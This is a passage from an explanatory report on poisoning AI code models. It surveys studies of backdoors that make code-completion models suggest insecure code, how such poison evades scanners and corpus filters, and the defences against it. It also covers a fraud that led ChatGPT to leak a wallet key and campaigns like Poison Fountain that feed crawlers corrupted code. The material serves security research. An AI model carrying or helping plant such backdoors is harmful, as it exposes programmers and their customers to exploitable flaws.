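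Random strings also make better evidence, as *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains. Suppose an author draws 100 strings at random, publishes one and keeps the others private. If a model later assigns the published string a higher probability than any of the other 99, the chance of that happening by luck is only 1 percent. An author who picks a phrase by hand can't calculate this chance, because the model might have learned the phrase elsewhere.

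Without a planted marker, authors have much less evidence that a model used their code. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) describes a method that tries to tell from a model's output whether the model trained on a given piece of code. It was right 84 percent of the time on an old type of model and 73 percent on CodeGPT, but did poorly on larger models such as StarCoder.

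A watermark could help an author show that a model was trained on their code despite a copyleft licence or a removal request. It would have done little for the programmers who sued over Copilot, because GitHub had already said that the model learned from public repositories. Their case has depended on whether the companies broke the law by using the code, which a watermark can't determine.

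## Experiments that made code-completion models suggest insecure code

CoProtector and FunPoison make a model worse at programming in general. Since 2020, security researchers have also studied poisoning that leaves a model about as good as before, except that it recommends insecure code in chosen situations. Most of this work is on code completion, where a model suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types. The researchers were concerned about criminals rather than aggrieved authors, but their experiments are among the most detailed on what a model can learn from planted code.

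### The first demonstration

A year before GitHub previewed Copilot, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) asked in *You Autocomplete Me* whether an attacker who could only add files to public repositories could change a code-completion model's suggestions. They chose three decisions that programmers often get wrong: how to encrypt data, which version of a secure-connection protocol to use, and how many times to hash a password. They tried to make the model suggest a well-known insecure choice first for each.

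The researchers trained two models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters, and the other was a rebuilt version of Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. For each insecure suggestion they wanted to induce, they added at least 800 poisoned files, or about 180,000 lines of code. They don't report what share of the corpus this was.

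The clean GPT-2 almost never ranked the insecure suggestion first. The poisoned GPT-2 did so in 100 percent of the test files for encryption, 90.5 percent for the protocol and 77.4 percent for passwords. Pythia was harder to poison. It ranked the insecure protocol first 39.5 percent of the time and never ranked the insecure encryption setting first. Neither model became less accurate overall, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the poisoning.

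These rates come from somewhat artificial tests, because the researchers inserted the relevant lines at random places in existing files. They also tried to limit the insecure suggestions to one chosen project, but this only partly worked. The poisoned GPT-2 ranked the insecure encryption setting first in about half of that project's files, but also in 22 percent of other files.

Schuster and colleagues then tested activation clustering and spectral signatures, two detectors that CoProtector's developers also used later. Even with some of the attacker's files to learn from, the detectors wrongly flagged between 18 and 90 percent of the clean data. Fine-pruning, which removes the least active parts of a network and then retrains it on data known to be clean, worked much better. In GPT-2 it cut the bad encryption answer from 100 percent to zero and the bad protocol from 90.5 to 0.1 percent,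 and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The researchers concluded that existing defences were largely ineffective, which seems too harsh for fine-pruning, at least for a developer who has a clean dataset.

### Files that scanners miss

A developer could also have found those files with a static scanner, a program that checks code for known weaknesses without running it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) asked whether poisoning would still work if such scanners found nothing. They compared Schuster's approach, which they called Simple, with two of their own that are harder to detect, Covert and TrojanPuzzle.

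They also changed the type of training. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of public models that Salesforce had already pretrained, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2 percent) were poisoned. The model had to write a complete insecure statement, whereas Schuster's models only had to pick one bad setting. For each of four common weaknesses, the researchers gave the model 40 unfinished programs and asked for several suggestions on each. The table shows how often at least one suggestion contained the intended flaw, averaged over the four weaknesses.

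| Model and fine-tuning set | Suggestions per program | Simple | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 10 | 42% | 41% | 20% |
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 50 | 57% | 55% | 39% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 10 | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 10 | 35% | 35% | 19% |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the same flaws for under 4 percent of programs on average, so poisoning caused most of the effect. But a programmer normally sees one or a few suggestions, not ten, so they would see the flaw less often than the table implies.

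Doubling the clean data halved the poisoned share to 0.1 percent but made little difference. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to large models' ability to memorise rare examples. The larger model was slightly harder to poison, but this may not always hold, because *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which the largest models were the most susceptible.

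More training on the same data made the attacks less successful. For one weakness, Covert's success rate fell from 77.5 percent after two passes through the data to 50 percent after ten. Fine-pruning also helped, but less than it had with GPT-2. It lowered Covert's success rate for the same weakness from 77.5 to 52.5 percent, and it was less effective when ten of the 10,000 supposedly clean files were poisoned.

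The 160 poisoned files came from ten originals, each copied sixteen times. In the Simple and Covert attacks the copies were identical, so BigCode's removal of exact duplicates would have reduced them to ten. TrojanPuzzle's copies differed slightly, and a filter for near duplicates might have caught many of them. The researchers mention this defence and argue that an attacker could adapt to it.

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the developer scans the model's suggestions as well as its training files. The three older attacks fail against such a developer because scanners detect the insecure code in the suggestions. CodeBreaker, the attack the researchers developed, disguises the flaw in both the training files and the suggestions.

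They used the 350-million-parameter CodeGen again, with 160 poisoned files in 80,000. In the main test, the trigger was a fixed phrase. With the trigger, 178 of 400 suggestions were insecure after one pass through the data and 123 after three. Without it, two were insecure after one pass and none after three. The poisoning did not lower the model's scores on HumanEval.

None of five static scanners flagged the disguised code. Llama 3 caught one of 30 flaws that the researchers had disguised to get past GPT-4, and Gemini Advanced caught five. GPT-4 also flagged 33 of 40 harmless snippets that used some of the same ordinary operations, so it was not a dependable judge. The language-model results are probably the most dated part of the study, because these models have become much better at finding flaws since 2024.

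Yan and colleagues also watched ten programmers use the poisoned model. The participants had an average of 5.7 years of experience, and six had a background in security. Nine accepted at least one of two planted flaws unchanged, and the tenth made small edits that left the flaws in place. The laboratory exercise was small and involved no real product, so people may be more careful at work.

### A trigger that strangers have to type

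A fixed trigger phrase works in an experiment but is less useful in a real attack, because programmers elsewhere have no reason to type it. Yan and colleagues therefore also tried a line that many programmers already write. After one pass, 157 of 400 suggestions were insecure with that line and 32 without it. This backdoor reached more people but was also easier to notice. Aghakhani and colleagues had dropped artificial phrases when they revised their study in January 2024. The rates in the table are for ordinary programs that need the kind of statement the attack targets.

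### What studies from 2025 and 2026 added

Most earlier experiments reported the poisoned share of the data. An open-source author controls the number of poisoned files but not how much other code a company collects, so it matters whether success depends on the number of poisoned files or their share of the data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* Their three small models wrote one-sentence summaries of Java functions, and the backdoor made them give a false summary.

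When Wang and colleagues poisoned one function in 10,000, it had no effect. Twenty in 200,000, the same share, worked on two of the models with every kind of trigger they tried, so the number of poisoned functions matters. But when they put 20 poisoned functions into the full dataset of 454,451, success ranged from 0 to 14 percent across six combinations of model and trigger, and only one combination exceeded 3 percent. The third model had already stopped responding at 100,000 functions. Their claim that 20 examples in the full dataset "successfully implants backdoors" is misleading because it is true only of their best case.

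They also trained on one example at a time, whereas developers usually average over many examples before each adjustment to the model. When 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80 percent with single examples to under 5 percent with batches of 32. Large developers use much bigger batches. However, the spectral-signature detector found none of the poisoned functions at the lowest poisoning rates.

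In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present CodeTracer, a tool a company could use after its model has been poisoned. It starts from a bad suggestion that a user has reported and uses a language model to look for the fine-tuning files that caused it. The researchers report consistently high accuracy against ten attacks, most of which used 20 poisoned examples alongside 80,000 clean files. The method requires the user to recognise the flaw and the company to have kept its training data. If both hold, CodeTracer is a greater risk to a maintainer who poisons their own code than to a stranger with a throwaway account, because the file leads back to a repository under the maintainer's name.

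Other researchers have tested attacks that don't rely on poisoned repositories. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes poisoning through users' feedback on a model's answers, which raised the rate of insecure choices to 53 percent in multiple-choice tests. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) targets the examples that a coding assistant looks up while it works. With 85 poisoned examples among some 12,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded 40 to 71 percent of the time even after the researchers added security guidance as a defence. This attack involves no training, so it is closer to prompt injection than to data poisoning. Attacks such as the one in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) differ from spoiling one's own code because they require the attacker to publish a poisoned model and persuade people to use it.

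### Why most of this work concerns fine-tuning

Schuster and colleagues could train on their whole corpus because their models were small. GPT-2 took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card. Aghakhani and colleagues tested three attacks on four weaknesses, so they needed twelve poisoned models for the first row of their table alone. Pretraining a modern code model for each one would cost far more than most university groups can afford, while fine-tuning a public model is cheap.

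Fine-tuning is also realistic, since many companies adapt an existing model instead of building one. Researchers also reuse earlier set-ups so that they can compare results. Gao and colleagues took their dataset and assumptions from CodeBreaker, which had taken much of its set-up from TrojanPuzzle. As a result, their July 2026 study still uses CodeGen. The smaller version of CodeGen used in the earlier work solved only about 5 percent of HumanEval's problems on its first attempt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, with up to 34 billion parameters, but also poisoned them during fine-tuning.

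Gao and colleagues explicitly assume that the pretrained model is clean. This is nearly the opposite of an aggrieved author's situation, because public code mostly enters a model in pretraining. The experiments measured the backdoor straight after the poisoned stage, with little or nothing to dilute it. Fine-pruning weakened the attacks but didn't always remove them. Later clean training might therefore do the same to poison from pretraining, but these studies didn't test that. A poisoned share of 0.2 percent also doesn't carry over directly to pretraining, since it would be about 1.8 billion tokens of StarCoder2's training data. However, Anthropic and two British institutes have since planted a simple backdoor during pretraining with only about 250 documents.

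### Criminals and protesters want different things

The attacker in these studies wants strangers to release software with a flaw that the attacker can exploit. This requires secrecy, a model good enough for people to keep using, and some way to find the victims afterwards. Attackers may have other aims. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that a cloud company might poison a model so that it recommends the company's own libraries instead of a rival's. In each case, the attacker gains from what the model's users do next.

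A protesting author usually wants to deter companies from taking code, make their models worse, or prove that the companies used it. A hidden backdoor doesn't deter anyone or make the model worse. After three passes, the smaller CodeGen solved 5.3 percent of HumanEval's problems on its first attempt when poisoned and 4.5 percent when clean. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues designed FunPoison to cause a large, visible fall in the same measure.

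The aims of these attacks and of aggrieved authors are most alike when an author wants to prove that a model was trained on their code. A watermark test checks for the kind of gap that CodeBreaker found between results with and without the trigger. But an author who wants this evidence can plant a harmless marker instead of insecure code.

As with jqwik, the harm would fall mainly on programmers, and in this case also on their customers. The company that trained the model would lose nothing until somebody discovered the poisoning. A vengeful author might still want the resulting scandal, but this would mean secretly putting strangers at risk for months in the hope of embarrassing a company, and protests against AI so far, including Link's, have been mostly open.

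### What one repository owner has and lacks

These experiments assume access that any repository owner has. Completion models learn from thousands of repositories, and Schuster and colleagues point out that each owner can add files to their own. Their attacker might have to inflate a project's popularity to get it into the training data, but an established maintainer already has enough GitHub stars. In 2020, about 600 stars put a Python project among the 5,000 most popular.

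The quantities are also plausible, at least for fine-tuning. One project can easily hold 160 files, and Wang and colleagues found that half of the Java repositories in their dataset had contributed at least 20 functions. Eight hundred files would be more conspicuous, since only 1.5 percent of the repositories in Schuster's corpus had more or larger files than the poisoned set.

But the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A maintainer doesn't know whether a company will collect the project, when it will train a model, or how it will filter the files. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that getting poisoned repositories into a dataset takes a lot of effort and may not work. The researchers could also measure the result of each attempt and adjust the poison, while a maintainer could only prompt the finished product, perhaps a year later.

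Most maintainers also lack the kind of code these attacks used. Aghakhani and colleagues searched a large collection of existing programs for files that dealt with the relevant task, then made their poisoned files from those. For one of the four security weaknesses they targeted, they found only 88 suitable files in over two gigabytes of Python. The date library contains no encryption or web pages, so its maintainer would have to add dozens of files unrelated to dates, and contributors would probably ask why they were there.

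Schuster's poisoned files also needed only to be valid Python, because nobody would ever run them. A maintainer could safely add code that meets only that standard in files that the project's users never run, but not elsewhere.

### Real cases

None of these studies documents a deployed code model poisoned through public repositories, but such poisoning could go unrecognized. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* explains that models often suggest insecure code without anyone's help, because they learn from public code that is full of old mistakes. A programmer who noticed a planted flaw would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and could not show otherwise without the training data.

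*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest known case, which was a fraud. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency on a particular trading site. The program sent the private key of his digital wallet to an address that belonged to thieves, and within 30 minutes of running it he had lost about $2,500. The thieves had recommended that address in documentation they posted on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

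It is a reasonable inference that ChatGPT learned the address from those pages in training, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. To test whether this was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues wrote ordinary-looking programming requests based on the contents of known scam sites and gave them to four models from 2024. On average, 4.24 percent of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. They then gave seven models from 2025 a set of 1,377 requests that had led all four earlier models to include such an address. The newer models did so between 12.9 and 47.3 percent of the time. The rate in everyday use must be far lower, because these requests were chosen for having already produced malicious addresses, but fraudulent material had evidently reached several companies' models.

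The thieves wanted money, and they needed a great many pages on several sites, not one repository. It helped them that the trading site offered no official way for programs to buy and sell, so there was little correct documentation besides their own false pages. A maintainer has a similar advantage with their own library, but not with encryption or web security, where millions of other files give the model better examples.

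## How many poisoned documents pretraining needs, and how many survive filtering

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the pretraining corpus, often 0.1 percent. For StarCoder2-15B that would be about 900 million tokens. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported that 250 documents were enough to plant one simple backdoor in every model size they tested. The Poison Fountain campaign has since cited the result. Whether it helps an aggrieved maintainer depends on what damage they want to do and whether their documents reach a corpus at all.

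### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. To separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, making eight set-ups in all. For each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every combination three times.

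Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

The researchers measured the attack's effect with perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the average prediction error that pretraining tries to reduce. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so it is low for sensible text and very high for gibberish. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended above 200,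 but with 100 the attack failed.

| Model size | Training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor was about as strong. It also tended to appear after a model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, which is about twice the length of the date library and an amount one person could publish.

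### Why the number mattered more than the share

Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and each poisoned document makes gibberish after the trigger slightly more likely. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to reverse the change. Adding more of them mostly spaces the poisoned documents further apart. This is probably the main reason that dilution had so little effect, but it wouldn't apply to poison that clean documents contradict, such as a false rule about leap years.

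Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out any dilution. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to pick up a backdoor. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, so the model adjusted to all of them at once, they needed more examples in total.

They also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of public language models (unrelated to the code-completion model of the same name) whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. The backdoor took about 4,000 poisoned examples, or four full batches, whether the model was a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost finished. Packing the poison into full batches probably accounts for part of the difference from 250, but the result is still a reason not to assume that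 250 would be enough for every backdoor.

Fine-tuning gave a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. In all three cases it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the trigger to work more than 80 percent of the time. They fitted the results with the formula

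success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent, which pushes the success rate towards 1. Making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number needed by only a handful. For Pythia's pretraining, the formula they settled on left out the size of the dataset altogether. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

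The number of poisoned examples needed varies a lot with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to teach a four-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to outside tools. None worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The kind of clean data can also matter. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model picked up a planted trait from 200 poisoned examples mixed with 4,800 clean ones of the same kind, but almost never when the clean examples were general instructions.

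Wang and colleagues' work on code summaries is a partial counterexample, because their 20 poisoned functions mostly lost their effect in the full dataset. Twenty may have been so close to the minimum needed that even mild dilution mattered.

The 250-document result applies more narrowly than its publicity suggests. The poison taught models to produce gibberish, which doesn't depend on context and so is easy to learn, whereas insecure code has to fit the program around it. The largest training set was 260 billion tokens, while OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's was more than 10 trillion. The researchers also put the poison straight into the training data, so it didn't have to get past filtering.

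### General decline depends on the share

A protester who wants to make code models worse would gain little from this kind of backdoor. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests and found no difference larger than one percentage point.

In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, examined general decline directly. They pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different shares of poison, trained a clean twin for each, and compared how well the two predicted ordinary text. They define the damage as

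Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and P is perplexity on clean text. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, the damage is 0.05, or 5 percent.

The damage Δ approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a varied with the model's size and the length of training. Halving the poisoned share halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

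If protesters get a fixed number of poisoned tokens, N, into a corpus of D tokens, the poisoned share is about N/D, so the damage shrinks in proportion to 1/D^a as the company collects more clean data. With an exponent of 1, making the corpus ten times larger cuts the damage to a tenth. A company could weaken the protest by training on more text, which it already wants to do.

Halder and colleagues devote much of their work to explaining the exponent. By a simple argument, it should be exactly 2. Training on clean data ends near a minimum of the prediction error. Poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near a minimum the error grows with the square of that movement. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, so part of this argument must fail for language models.

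They suggest that the problem is rare patterns, which language has in great numbers. A model doesn't finish learning them before training stops. The longer training runs, the fewer are left to learn, but the more the poison has influenced the model too. Say the unlearned part shrinks as T^(−β) over training time T, while the poison's influence grows as ε·T^γ. The two are equal when T is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), at which point each is about ε^(β/(β+γ)). The damage goes with their product, which gives

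a = 2β / (β + γ).

If the model learns the clean patterns faster than the poison builds up, β is larger than γ and the exponent lies between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues expect this for the larger models late in training. In smaller models, they expect the exponent to start at 1 and fall as training goes on. They say the assumptions connecting this to real training still need to be established.

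They also exactly solved a simplified mathematical model in which the exponent depended on how much clean data the learner had for each pattern. In one case it was 1 when clean examples were plentiful and 0.5 when they were scarce. At 0.5, a hundredth of the poison still does a tenth of the damage, because there are few clean examples to counteract each bad one. This fits Nightshade's scarcity argument, which may also hold for code that uses obscure libraries.

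We can't tell from these experiments how much harm a realistic protest would do. Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small shares. Their poison was also an odd choice for measuring general decline, because it was gibberish or French that followed a fixed trigger, and a model could learn to confine most of the bad behaviour to text after the trigger. Poison without a trigger might do more damage to performance on ordinary text. The models were also trained on general web text, so the effect of pretraining on poisoned code, which the FunPoison study left open, is still unknown.

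In StarCoder2's training data, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.00005 percent of the total. That might be enough for a protester to plant a backdoor that nobody triggers, but it is probably far too little to make the model measurably worse.

### From web page to corpus

All of these researchers controlled the training data, whereas an outsider has to get material into it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this was feasible. They examined ten large datasets and found two methods. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored copies, so whoever buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. Doing this for 0.01 percent of a large image dataset costs about $60, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online hostility to AI.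 The other method was to edit a site such as Wikipedia shortly before somebody copied it for training. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 paper that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on such a dataset at the time. They proposed checking that downloaded files still match the originals, and delaying or randomising the copying so that moderators have time to undo bad edits. Neither defence would do much against maintainers, who supply the originals and whose edits moderators don't undo.

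Getting onto a page that a crawler visits is only part of the way, because curation may still remove the material. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed the whole route in July 2026 for comments that strangers leave on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)
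= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

Each of the last two assumes that the comment passed the earlier steps. To estimate them, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release for comment sections. They then replaced real comments in the saved copies with poisoned ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. They posted nothing on live websites. Scaled to 100,000 pages, their estimates are as follows.

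| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three rows add up to the 5.5 percent that passes filtering, and the final figure is about 0.13 percent. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons other than the poison.

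Even this small probability amounts to a lot of text. Someone who commented on every available page would affect more of Dolma 3's documents than Wikipedia supplies, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of them. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus.

That estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. In a larger sample, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23 percent of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If the other rates stayed the same, an attacker who didn't create accounts would succeed about 0.03 percent of the time. Many sites also block automated posting in ways that a saved copy doesn't show. A comment of a few dozen words is much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 comments might not have the same effect as 250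 documents.

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, and this could stop the gibberish attack almost completely. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase poisoned pages, the gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of them. Claims in ordinary English, such as "one company's products are better than another's", survived in 65.3 percent.

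The calculation can also rule out a poisoning route. Graf and colleagues applied it to advertisements that networks automatically insert into web pages, and none of the advertisers' text reached the extracted pages.

### What later training leaves

Poison from pretraining also has to survive the training that follows. Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, and the German backdoor slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't explain why because they had only three mixtures to compare.

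Fine-tuning aimed at the behaviour worked much better. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, a hundred such examples cut its success rate to below 30 percent. The test favoured the defence, because the new examples taught the exact opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples so well. They didn't try this kind of training on the 72 gibberish models, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown an attack that survives realistic later training.

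Graf and colleagues planted opinions such as "Boeing is better than Airbus" in models of five sizes. They then instruction-tuned the models, which means fine-tuning them on examples of helpful answers to turn them from text predictors into assistants. The table shows how much more often models with 0.1 percent of their pretraining tokens poisoned preferred the promoted company than clean models did.

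| Model size | Before instruction tuning | After | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The larger models had learned the opinions just as well but retained less of them after instruction tuning. With a hundredth of the poison, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 after. Graf and colleagues tested each pair of companies on only 20 new questions, so the gaps of one to three points in the larger models may be noise.

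In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were more likely to show backdoor behavior after clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor, planted during pretraining, makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. Their models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1 percent of it poisoned. After the clean training, they gave the agents 32 attempts at each task and counted the tasks on which the command appeared at least once. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the rate rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it rose from 2.1 to 10.5 percent.

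The two studies differ in so many ways that model size may not explain why they disagree. One planted a mild preference, which ordinary training examples could easily contradict, while the other planted a fixed response to a particular trigger, which clean examples would rarely contradict.

Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, using the rare string and the largest model. With 2,500 documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, the command appeared on 1.4 percent of tasks, compared with 20 percent in a matching run with 200 times as many documents. Each figure comes from a single run, and an intermediate amount was less effective than the smallest. Even so, the amount of poison clearly mattered for this behaviour. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus, because the corpus was always the same size.

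The command was fixed text that the model could memorise. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining could make a coding agent insert flaws suited to each program it edits. Attacks like CodeBreaker came closer to that, but through fine-tuning.

### The missing estimate for code repositories

Nobody appears to have published an estimate like Graf and colleagues' for code repositories. The nearest figure covers only filtering. Zhang and colleagues ran code generated by Poison Fountain through a reconstruction of StarCoder2's filtering steps, and 93.6 percent of it passed, compared with 95.0 percent of real code from GitHub. Two thirds of the generated samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. The filters evidently don't check for such faults, as BigCode's description of them suggests.

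A high pass rate at the filters doesn't show how much bad code reaches a corpus, because the code also has to get through other steps, such as collection, licence checks and deduplication. Zhang and colleagues found output from Poison Fountain and similar tools in Common Crawl, so crawlers do collect some of it, but Common Crawl is a web archive, not a collection of repositories.

The figures for web comments can't fill the gap because source code enters a training corpus through a different process. A maintainer doesn't need someone else's page to accept comments. Corpus builders normally download source files whole, so text extraction can't lose them, and filters for English prose make little sense for Java. Multiplying the 93.6 percent by the web-comment rates therefore wouldn't give a meaningful estimate.

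Researchers could measure how many files survive filtering by planting harmless text instead of poison. They could ask the owners of a few hundred repositories, with different licences and levels of popularity, to add a random string to a file, and then look for the strings in the next release of an open corpus such as The Stack. This would give a survival rate for that corpus only. The rates for commercial laboratories would still be unknown because they don't publish their corpora.

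## Poison Fountain and other campaigns to feed crawlers corrupted code

Poison Fountain is a campaign to damage AI models by giving crawlers corrupted training data, much of it code with subtle mistakes. The technology site The Register brought it to wide attention in January 2026. The campaign supplies the corrupted data and asks website owners to pass it on to crawlers. The date library's maintainer could therefore take part through the library's website without changing the library itself or harming its users.

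### The people behind Poison Fountain

The organisers are anonymous. According to Futurism, an insider told The Register that members work for major US AI companies and that the situation was "escalating in a way the public is not generally aware of". The claim about their employers deserves some caution because nobody appears to have confirmed it and it makes their warning sound more authoritative. The group may be very small. Zhang and colleagues describe Poison Fountain as a service run by its developer, who wrote 53.6 percent of the posts with a known author on the campaign's Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions there between February and June 2026.

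The group says on its website that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because it agrees with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. The insider told The Register that "what's left is weapons", because they thought regulation couldn't stop a technology that had already spread around the world.

Open-source authors who object to training mostly want credit, payment or a way to refuse, but Poison Fountain's statement doesn't ask for payment or consent. In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion of the campaign, one reader compared it to copy protection, in which companies that pay get real data and companies that steal get poison. Another reader replied that the website didn't read like that at all, which seems right. Some aggrieved authors may have joined for their own reasons, but the campaign itself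 is poor evidence that authors' resentment leads to poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the 164 code samples, more than half had broken logic and more than half misused a real programming interface. One program recorded an empty value when it had data and tried to record the data when there was none. About a third of the samples had no faults and would only give a company more code to train on.

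### Nepenthes and Iocaine

Nepenthes, an older tool released in January 2025, is a tarpit that traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages full of generated nonsense. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that its developer, whom it calls Aaron, was "just fed up" with crawlers that ignored robots.txt and wanted to fight back "even if it's not successful". According to cusy's *How LLM agents endanger open-source projects*, the aim was both to waste AI companies' resources and to poison their training data.

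Nepenthes became popular much faster than Aaron expected, after the writer Cory Doctorow shared another commentator's praise for it. It soon inspired a similar trap, Iocaine. At a meeting of internet engineers in July 2026, Silvers told a research group about an experiment in attracting bots and named Nepenthes among its inspirations (*Feeding the Crawlers*, 2026).

The traps are better at wasting a crawler's time than at poisoning a model. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler through their own copy of Iocaine and through an ordinary site with similar pages. It finished the ordinary site after 395 requests but still had 5,053 pages waiting on Iocaine when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. But Iocaine's pages contained little besides titles, strings of words and links, and at most 3.8 percent passed any of the three sets of text filters in the test. Nepenthes' pages were closer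 to prose, but no more than 6.7 percent passed.

A trap can still produce text that survives filtering. In one blogger's trap, 69.1 percent of the archived pages passed the filters behind FineWeb, a public collection of web text for pretraining. When the researchers rebuilt the trap's page layout and filled it with their own nonsense, 91.9 percent passed. Small differences in layout had large effects on the pass rate, but filling the pages with nonsense had very little effect.

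### Slopinator

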